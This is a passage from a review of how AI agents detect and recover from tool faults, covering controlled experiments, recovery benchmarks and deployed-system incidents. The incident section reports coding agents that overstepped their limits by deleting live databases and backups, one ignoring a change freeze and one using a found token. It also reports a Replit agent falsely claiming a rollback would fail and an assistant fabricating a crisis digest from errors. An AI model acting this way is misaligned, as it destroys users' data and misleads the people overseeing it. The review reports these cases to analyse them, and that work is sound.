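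None of these studies controls whether the agent notices a fault, and the same circumstances may affect both noticing and recovery. Suppose an agent meets 100 easy faults and 100 hard ones. It notices 90 of the easy faults and 50 of the hard ones. It recovers from 80% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones, whether it notices them or not. Of the 140 faults it noticed, it recovers from 82, or 59%. Of the 60 it missed, it recovers from 18, or 30%. The recovery rate is about twice as high for the faults it noticed, even though noticing has no effect on recovery. Comparing only faults of the same type, such as timeouts, would not remove this problem if some are harder to deal with than others.

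The bias can also make noticing look useless even when it helps, if agents mostly notice the conspicuous faults and those faults do the most damage.

Researchers also have to infer noticing from what an agent writes or does. An agent may spot a wrong value and say nothing, or remark that a result "looks unusual" out of habit. Kraishan compared the judge's labels with a person's on 92 trials, and they agreed on 86%. If the mistakes in the other 14% are unrelated to recovery, they make any real link between noticing and recovery look weaker than it is.

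Duan and colleagues also count a targeted correction as a sign of recognition. This includes agents that notice an error without saying so, but it makes the measures of recognition and recovery less independent, because an agent that starts to fix an error is more likely both to count as having noticed it and to recover.

Although researchers cannot randomly assign whether an agent notices something, they can give an alarm to a random half of the runs, or run each task with and without one, as Panthi and Abdelfattah do.

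## Controlled comparisons of what an agent is given after an alarm

Researchers can measure the effect of a warning directly by running each task with and without it. They can also find out which part of the warning helps by changing one part at a time.

### Learning what a normal result looks like

Panthi and Abdelfattah built a detector for silent faults, called Outcome Monitors, which learns rules about tool results from runs without faults. It accepts a rule only if every result it has seen obeys it, and most types of rule also need a minimum number of examples. The main types are:

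- Repetition: a field repeats part of the request, such as the flight number.
- Positive number: a field such as a price is always above zero.
- Known values: a field such as the currency only ever takes a few values.
- Arithmetic: one number is always the same linear function of another, y = αx + β.
- Format: the expected fields are present and hold the right type of data.

Runs of 400 tasks produced about 15,000 rules in under two seconds. Each test task used only rules learned from other tasks. In an audit, the detector flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results.

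When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged with a warning that the agent is free to ignore. In one case, a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of a whole number. The warning named the tool, the field, the expected type and the actual type, then suggested trying the same tool again or a different weather service.

The list contains only tools the agent could already call, but it still gives the agent new information because the tools' own descriptions don't indicate which tool can replace which.

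### The same tasks with and without a warning

The main experiment used 80 tasks, each with a silent fault, from ToolMaze, the benchmark of temporary and permanent tool faults. Each of four models did every task twice, once with the monitor and once without. A separate repeat of the experiment used a fifth model, MiniMax M3.

| Model | Completed without monitor (of 80) | Completed with monitor (of 80) |
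|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 | 25 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 | 20 |

Across the first four models, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The monitor turned failure into success in 62 pairs of runs and success into failure in seven. In both versions, the agent already had instructions to check tool results for missing or implausible values, so a general reminder does not explain the gain.

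Most runs with the monitor still failed. When DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated the tasks, the monitor raised an alarm in 67 of 80 runs, and the number of completed tasks rose from 13 to 25. If all 12 extra successes came from runs with an alarm, and those tasks were no harder than the rest, agents completed about 34% of tasks after an alarm and would have completed about 16% without one. These are rough estimates of *s* and *u* in the rescue-rate formula, with task completion standing in for rescue. At these rates, a perfect detector would add only about two more successes, so most of the remaining failures come from the response to alarms.

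### The list of tools mattered most

To find out which part of the warning helped, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran two DeepSeek models on 57 other tasks, making 114 runs of each version:

| Warning attached to every tool result | Tasks completed (of 114) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| General caution | 30 |
| General caution and list of recovery tools | 43 |

The caution alone did no better than no warning, while adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 20.2). Most of the gain over no warning came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 12 completed tasks to 24, while DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 17 to 19.

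An alarm without a list may still be useful. Here the caution came with every result, including the correct ones, so the agent couldn't use it to tell which result was wrong. In a separate test on simulated retail tasks, the warning appeared only on suspect results and described the broken rule without listing any tools. It clearly helped with one of the two kinds of fault.

Extra diagnostic detail made no detectable difference. Agents given the list completed 40 of 114 tasks when the warning described the broken rule and 43 when they were told only that the result might be unreliable. But a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the list itself, so the extra detail could still have a moderate benefit.

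A separate experiment also found that giving the agent options helped more than giving it detail. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small language models play 50 short text adventure games. Each model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program rejected the plan if any command was invalid. The model had four attempts in total.

| Feedback after an invalid command | Games won, Qwen 14B | Games won, Llama 8B |
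|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and text of the invalid command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, with a list of valid commands | 36 | 29 |

Writing the same information as ordinary prose worked about as well (35 and 29 wins). These games take only two steps to win, so a list of valid commands reveals much of the solution. It would help less in a long task where many valid actions make no progress.

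### Where the monitor made no difference

The monitor helped most when a fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. In the retail tasks, when an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 6 of 50 runs without the monitor and 20 of 50 with it. When the amounts in an order did not add up, it completed 35 of 50 runs with or without the monitor, because the monitor rescued nine runs and spoiled nine others.

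On 32 held-out tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the agent completed 25 in each version. The monitor raised an alarm in every faulty run, but the agent completed 23 of the tasks both with and without it.

In ToolMaze runs without a fault, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks in both versions. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, though some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Suppose that the monitor raises completion by g points when there is a fault and lowers it by h points when there isn't. If a share π of runs contain a fault, the monitor helps overall when

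π × g > (1 − π) × h

At the best estimates, h is zero and the monitor helps however rare faults are. At the pessimistic ends of the 95% intervals, g is 11.25 and h is 5.26, so at least 32% of runs would need to contain a fault for the monitor to help. Most working systems probably have a far lower fault rate, so a developer would need to measure h on ordinary traffic before relying on the monitor.

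The detector also missed more faults when the person designing the faults did not know the detector's rules. On faults modelled on real incidents, detection fell to about 46%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the detector caught 25 of 30 faults that appeared in structured values, but only 6 of 27 that appeared in plausible text.

The monitor did not change the completion rate in this test, where agents finished about two thirds of tasks without it. But the completion rate doesn't reflect some of the harm. Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the false value in 122 runs without the monitor. In 27 of them, the value reached a later tool call or the final answer, and 17 of those 27 still counted as successes.

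### AgentFaultBench: advice that included when to stop

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) found much less benefit from advice. The agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. They had to read some files, open an issue, write a report and verify the result. The faults included rate limits (temporary refusals after too many requests), bursts of server errors and a loss of permission.

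An agent that tried to finish with steps missing could receive one message and another turn. The neutral message invited it to continue and said it could keep or revise its answer. The guided message listed the unfinished steps and included the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

| Model | Pairs where only guided succeeded | Pairs where only neutral succeeded | Effect of guidance (percentage points) |
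|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 |

Some runs of the last two models have no recorded outcome. Depending on how those runs would have ended, the effect for GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. After the guided message, the agent called no more tools and reported that the limit had stopped it from finishing. The instruction to report incomplete work is an obvious possible cause, but Gupta could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

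Automatically repeating the failed call worked well for these faults. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 21 of 48 runs with rate limits when it received neither message. The model succeeded in 46 runs when the software repeated the failed call once, and also in 46 when the model received the neutral message.

A revised policy, which gave the agent a message with what the software had recorded and a suggested next step, did better. For example, if an agent created an issue but never received the confirmation, the message would include the fact that the issue existed. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs with these messages, compared with 72 after a neutral message. On new but closely related tasks, it did so in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 after a neutral message.

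GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost no room to improve because they already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome. Bad advice can still hurt stronger models. In an earlier study, guidance lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 7.9 points, with 17 losses and no wins. All the losses occurred during bursts of server errors.

### A single sentence in an error message

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how the wording of error messages affects recovery. They saved a simulated task just before a tool call, made the call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. The table shows average recovery for five OpenAI models, with 24 scenarios per fault.

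| Error message | Expired login | Rate limit | Missing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed" | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Cause only | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| Cause and a general instruction | 84% | 6% | 28% |
| Cause and the exact call to make | 84% | 88% | 53% |
| Cause and a step the agent cannot take | 45% | 8% | 0% |

When a call failed because of a rate limit, telling agents the cause reduced recovery from 59% to 5%. Agents that saw only "Operation failed" often tried again, while those told about the limit usually stopped. Adding "Wait before retrying" barely helped, perhaps because the agents had no clock and no way to wait. Naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%.

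The largest model, GPT-6 Astra, had the biggest drop in recovery when given an instruction it could not follow. With an expired login, it recovered 75% of the time when the message gave only the cause. When the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which the model could not do, recovery fell to 6%, although a login tool was available. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally.

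The wording of the message hardly mattered when the agent's own call was faulty, for example because it gave a number in the wrong format. The agent could see its mistake in the call itself, and recovery stayed within four points across messages.

Recovery in this experiment isn't always the best outcome. The simulated service accepted an immediate retry after a rate limit, which a real one might refuse. An agent that stops when it lacks permission may be doing what its owner wants.

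### Why both results can be right

Panthi and Abdelfattah compared giving the agent a warning with giving it none, so their main result includes any benefit from learning that something is wrong. Gupta compared two messages, one with extra advice, that were both sent when the agent tried to finish too soon. Both messages gave the agent another turn and could prompt it to reconsider, so the difference in results measures only what the extra advice added.

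The agents also needed different kinds of help. In ToolMaze, a wrong result looked normal, and the agent often needed another tool that it could not easily identify. In GitLab, the rate-limit error was explicit, and the agent only had to repeat its last call. A list of unfinished steps gave it no new option, and the instruction to report incomplete work gave it a reason to stop.

Both studies found little benefit on tasks where agents succeeded without help, so part of their disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Panthi and Abdelfattah drew their main sample from the difficult part of ToolMaze, where agents that received no warning failed about nine times in ten.

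### When the cause is the missing piece

Some agents can carry out a repair but don't detect that one is needed. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) had language models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks with hidden traps. In one task, the robot had to put cubes in a box covered by a transparent lid. Claude Opus 5.5 interpreted the arm's early stop as contact with the bottom of the box, left the cubes on the lid, and reported success.

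On traps involving misleading shapes or hidden physical properties, telling the agent the cause raised recovery from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra. This produced most of the gain that giving them the repair itself did. In two tasks where failure was hard to see, including the one with the lid, telling Claude Opus 5.5 to check every goal raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%.

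Knowing the cause is enough when the remedy follows from it and the agent can carry it out. An agent that learns about the lid can work out that the lid should be removed, but learning that a temperature has the wrong format doesn't tell an agent which other weather service to call. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered only 61% of the time after learning the cause, partly because it was much worse at grasping objects.

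Because the cause is often unknown in advance, Xie and colleagues also tried general instructions, such as testing assumptions with small reversible movements and changing at least one important physical choice after a failed attempt. With GPT-6.1 Sol, success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, but first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

Diagnosis can also help whoever writes the warning. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) argues that advice chosen without a diagnosis often doesn't fit the failure, as when an agent that has attempted an impossible physical action receives a manual for software tools. The recovery system in *Sentry* (2026) chooses its advice based on the type of failure, and removing this step lowered its scores on both benchmarks. The tool list in Outcome Monitors also depends on knowing which tool returned the suspect result, so the software needs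 a diagnosis to choose the options, though the agent may not need to see it.

### Training agents to recover

Developers can also train an agent to recover, which might make it less dependent on the warning. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four open-weight models on more than 50,000 examples of tool failures followed by repairs. When a tool fails in use, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the matching remedy.

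| Model | Recovery, untrained | Trained, without lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 24% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen 14B | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 81% | 96% |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 49% | 80% |

Training helped a great deal, but the trained models still gained 15 to 31 points when given a specific remedy at the moment of failure. They also reported fewer false successes, with Llama's falling from 82% to 19% of tool failures.

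These figures probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 wrote the repairs in the training examples, simulated the tools and marked the results against a guide to the expected remedies, so the trained models may have partly learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly. Vuddanti and colleagues also say that the method works on unfamiliar errors, but the recovery rates they give as evidence are the same as those from the main test, so it is hard to tell how well the method transfers.

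*Bench2Robust* trained a small Qwen model on retail tasks with faulty tools, but transfer was weak. In some training runs, retrying could work, while in others the agent had to switch tools or had no route left. Separately, *Bench2Robust* gave the agent recovery notes specific to each type of task. The notes contained a map of alternative tools, rules such as retrying before switching, and estimates of how often runs recovered from each error. The table shows success rates with injected faults.

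| Version | New retail tasks | Airline | General tool use | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 30.7% | 13.5% | 19.3% |
| Trained on retail | 26.4% | 33.4% | 15.0% | 20.2% |
| Recovery notes only | 36.9% | 36.6% | 16.5% | 21.1% |
| Both | 40.8% | 39.7% | 18.5% | 21.9% |

Training alone added 6.3 points on new retail tasks but no more than 2.7 elsewhere, and the telecom gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The original model completed only 21% of telecom tasks even when every tool worked, so recovery was not its main problem there.

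The notes improved results more than the training did in every column. In a separate comparison, most of the notes' benefit came from the map and rules, which added 10.5 points, while the recovery estimates alone added 1.7. The published gains from the notes may be hard to match in practice, because the system updated its estimates after each test task using the benchmark's grading, which an agent in real use seldom has.

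The notes' map of alternative tools is little use to an agent that sees no reason to change tools, so the agent also needs an alarm. The notes raised success from 6% to 31% in runs with server errors, where the agent could see that something had gone wrong. In runs with plausible but false values, success fell from 34% to 29% with the notes.

### Matching the warning to the agent

For a silent fault, a warning should identify the suspect result and name an action the agent can take with its own tools. An explicit error already signals the fault, so the message needs to name only the action, and software can often take that action for the agent by repeating the call. If the cause makes the remedy obvious, a capable agent may need to be told only the cause. An agent that keeps failing after being told the remedy needs a better controller or a person to take over.

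Weaker agents generally have more to gain from a list of options, but developers can't assume that stronger agents will ignore bad advice. An instruction to stop should state when it applies, such as after a loss of permission, so that the agent doesn't end the task because of a one-second delay.

These experiments reward agents for finishing, which makes persistence look safer than it is. *Bench2Robust* assumes that a call that returns an explicit error has changed nothing, so retrying is harmless. In real use, a payment can go through before its confirmation is lost, and a second attempt then charges the customer twice. A warning about a failed payment therefore also needs to include whether the money has moved, or how to check.

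## Incidents in deployed systems

Experimenters choose the fault and know when it begins. After an incident in a deployed system, investigators have to work out what the fault was and when it began from logs, video and people's memories, and the company involved usually holds most of the evidence. A handful of incidents are still documented well enough to show roughly which step between warning and outcome failed.

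### Cruise: a harmful fallback after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise made public.

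| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is obstructing the car |
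| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi could have avoided her completely by braking when she entered its lane. The command to brake came half a second later, so the warning was too late to prevent the collision itself.

The dragging had a different cause. The car detected the crash and stopped, but its software misidentified the type of crash. Cruise acknowledged that this led the car to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map contributed to the attempt to pull over.

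The car was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Following its fallback policy, it dragged a trapped woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Staying put would have been much safer, so *s* was below *u* in the rescue-rate formula.

The software never detected that someone was under the car, but a cruder alarm then registered that the wheels were slipping, and the car stopped. Without that alarm, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. A detector can evidently help without identifying the cause if the response it triggers is safe, though here the final stop came five seconds after the wheels first spun.

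Remote staff had no chance to intervene, because the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for human help after a collision. He suggests the car may have moved so soon because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis that blocked traffic.

The human response also failed. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander called them two minutes after the crash. Twenty minutes in, Cruise's incident team classified the event as a minor collision, although the company's remote staff had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. As on the hospital wards, staff failed to relay what they knew.

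Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the collision subsystem could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash, according to *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

### Waymo in a power cut: too many requests at once

A car that waits for human help can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker.

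On the day of a San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride, some with their hazard lights flashing.

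The cars had detected the problem and sent requests for help, so the failure was in *a*, the response to a timely warning. This was a real instance of the burst of requests that an earlier section's staffing calculation had assumed. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so nobody outside the company can work out how many more staff it would have needed.

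More staff might not have cleared every jam. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking each other. A remote worker who handles one car at a time may free a car that still can't move until the one in front does.

Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, a fallback that didn't require an answer to each request. It has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some of the human checks. The change is worthwhile only if the cars' unconfirmed choices are nearly always safe. The 7,000 crossings don't establish that, because humans may have confirmed some of them.

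Cruise's car needed to wait and Waymo's cars needed to move, so no fixed rule about asking for help would have suited both.

### Waymo on the freeway: closures that cars drove past

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramps. The failure was therefore in detection, and no fallback could have helped because nothing triggered one.

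Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* It resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) also reports Waymo's statement that the construction-zone encounters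 caused no injuries or collisions.

The public record doesn't show whether the November cars failed to detect the closure or recognised it and responded badly. In the patrol incident, the car presumably detected the vehicles it was trying to pass, so its software more likely misinterpreted what they were doing. To resume, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

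For a company running a fleet, each incident also warns that similar ones may follow. Waymo noticed the pattern in April and acted on it within weeks, but its fixes did not prevent further incidents. The DMV found that cars entered the Route 101 closure "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

### Replit: a false report that the data were gone

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him that restoring an earlier version would not work.

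That was false. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and he admitted in posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025) that "the rollback did work". Replit's introductory documentation already stated that a rollback covered database changes, as The Stack (2025) pointed out.

The freeze did not prevent the deletion because the agent could still run the command. Rescue then nearly failed because the agent gave wrong information about a response that worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started rebuilding, a recoverable loss could have become permanent.

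When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked at empty query results. This explanation deserves little weight because the agent was also wrong about the rollback. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode. Separating the databases and restricting the agent to planning limit the damage it can do, regardless of whether it understands the situation.

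### PocketOS: a rescue from outside the agent's reach

A similar deletion in April 2026 left PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with no obvious way to recover its data. A coding agent in the program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

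Abdelwahab, of the hosting company Railway, explained that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the command needed no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume, so the same request deleted them too.

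Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but it restored everything within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) mentions that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups, which may be where the data came from. The rescue came too late to prevent a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers.

No detector would have given a person time to act within nine seconds. Railway's main remedy was to allow more time for recovery. Volumes deleted through its website had always been recoverable for 48 hours, but those deleted by a direct command disappeared at once. The 48-hour period now applies to both, so a customer who notices the next morning can undo the deletion.

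In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which the agent could not touch, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

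### Silent failures in one assistant system

A deleted database soon attracts attention, but many failures don't. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed. Wu sorted them by how each error escaped attention:

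| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | Correct code fails because the live machine behaves differently from the test machine | 1 |
| Design mismatch | The code relies on an assumption that is false in real use, such as where a file is stored | 4 |
| Swallowed or diluted error | Software discards the error or strips out its cause | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turns an error or a misleading input into a believable report | 4 |
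| Missed step or blind diagnostic tool | Nobody completes a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool reports "nothing found" because it was denied access | 8 |

In one incident, a character-encoding fault filled a store of notes with error messages. A language model that was supposed to find patterns in the notes wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*. It is a particularly bad form of silent fault because the model turned an explicit error into something that looked normal.

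Several failures came after a problem had been detected. During a nine-hour outage of the system's message gateway, a quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, a second monitor logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking. Across the 22 incidents, Wu counted at least 28 times when an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form.

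A person reading the system's output was the first to catch roughly 70% of the failures, while 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks mostly passed. Wu acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because a fault that the tests caught never became a silent failure. The owner was also unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

Wu's audit of 15 incidents is more useful for judging detectors. The existing checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, but the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again. In 12 cases, the existing checks missed the problem because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. Researchers can build tests from such a record, as Panthi and Abdelfattah did when they based injected faults on Wu's classes.

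### Why frequencies are hard to get from incidents

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of break can occur, which matters because developers may dismiss a scenario as too far-fetched to plan for. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking the pedestrian through the collision, even though it had just happened.

A failure rate also requires a count of successes. Waymo has said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. If all 13 incidents behind the recall happened in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the failure rate would be about one in 29,000 passages. But most of those passages may have been past roadworks on ordinary streets. If only one in a thousand involved a closed freeway, the failure rate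 at closed freeways would be about one in 29.

Successful rescues are especially likely to go uncounted. A car that stops in time doesn't lead to a recall, and a customer who quickly restores a deleted volume has little reason to tell a newspaper. The three data recoveries at Replit, PocketOS and the University of Chicago became known because the deletions were alarming. Suppose agents meet 1,000 unfamiliar situations and 900 end in rescue, but the press covers half of the failures and only one rescue in a hundred. Readers would see 50 failures and 9 rescues, so the rescue rate would appear to be about 15% instead of 90%.

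Failures go unreported too. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo described asking an agent to look into a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and its disk. The thread had no public replies. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help after the direct command deleted a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Less than two weeks later, PocketOS lost its data through the same command. Its founder's posts drew wide attention, and Railway found a way to restore everything. The two cases may have differed technically, but publicity may also affect whose data gets recovered.

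Even reports of a known incident can omit the details most relevant to detection and rescue. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and journalists saw a video that ended at the impact. On that evidence, the crash would have looked like a collision followed by a prompt stop. Koopman warns that the later investigation reports may also present events in the light most favourable to Cruise. Reports can also overstate harm. The OECD's AI-generated summary of the PocketOS case records "significant data loss", although Railway says the customer has all its data back.

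Wu's collection has a similar gap, since it cannot include failures that nobody has noticed. Researchers can avoid this by checking every run, whether or not anyone complained. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about one run in six. This is a failure rate only for the selected test tasks. A company could estimate the rate for its deployed agents by checking a random sample of ordinary runs, including those that raised no alarm.

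## Designing evaluations that measure rescue

Incident reports leave out most successful rescues, but testers can count them by causing problems on purpose and recording what happens. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do part of this, although most still measure task recovery rather than rescue.

### Telling recovery apart from competence

An agent that fails after a fault may be bad at recovering or simply bad at the task. Recovery-Bench was an early attempt to separate the two. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes how testers gave a weak model, GPT-4o mini, a set of command-line tasks and kept the runs that failed. Other models then took over the files and history from those runs.

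The research paper *Recovery-Bench* treats resilience to an earlier agent's mistakes as a distinct measure of performance. The models tested completed an average of 11.2% of tasks when they took over after such mistakes, compared with 26.3% from a fresh start. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a fresh start but third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery despite a fresh-start score of only 20.2%. All of these models are now dated. In recovery, models did worst when they received the full list of earlier commands and best when they received only the files.

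Part of the drop may come from task difficulty, since the recovery tasks are ones that GPT-4o mini failed and are probably harder than average. Unless the fresh-start scores cover the same tasks, the comparison exaggerates how much the leftover mistakes lower scores. The benchmark also starts after a whole run has failed, when the task may no longer be possible.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, deal with competence by running each task twice, once with a fault and once without. They count recovery only where the agent succeeded without the fault:

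conditional recovery rate = pairs with success in both runs ÷ pairs with success in the fault-free run

In the main study, a tool carries out an instruction, such as charging a customer, but the connection drops before the agent receives the confirmation. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of 2,880 fault-free runs. Their conditional recovery rate, which includes only the cases where the fault-free run succeeded, was 46.7%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs of fault-free and faulty runs would give 39.0%, but that would count tasks the agents could not do anyway as failed recoveries.

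When the response was simply to retry, the newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, had a conditional recovery rate of 21.5%, compared with 42.8% for the two Llama models. The two pairs were about equally competent. Sah and colleagues also checked the outside service's records and found that retrying had made the Llama models repeat an action, such as a charge, in 53% of trials.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table shows conditional recovery rates for the two newer models on four tasks that change an external system in several steps.

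| Response | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change complete, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking made a large difference once the change was complete. When the change was only half finished, checking worked on just one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new service already existed and continue from there. On the other three, either the check did not reveal the half-finished state or the agent had no permitted way to repair it.

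### SecondChance: the same mistake, with four levels of help

A single success score can hide a lot. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 real mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, phone apps and other software, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. Their software restores the situation immediately after the mistake, and a new agent continues from there. Each agent faces every mistake four times, with increasing help:

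- No help.
- A notice that an earlier action was a mistake.
- The notice and the location of the mistake.
- A description of the mistake and a plan for repairing it.

Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix for each mistake. They found and carried out a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 had one. This helps distinguish an agent that missed a fix from one that had no fix available. No run corrected any of the 15 mistakes proved to have no fix.

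The evaluation scored separately whether the agent corrected the mistake, left protected information intact, completed the task and told the user what had gone wrong. A complete recovery requires all four, or just the first three if the task has no user to tell.

| Help | Corrected, 12 models | Complete recovery, 12 models | Corrected, GPT-6.1 Sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
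| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

The notice is roughly what a perfect detector would provide, and it made almost no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model, was tested on only 75 of the mistakes, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the average.

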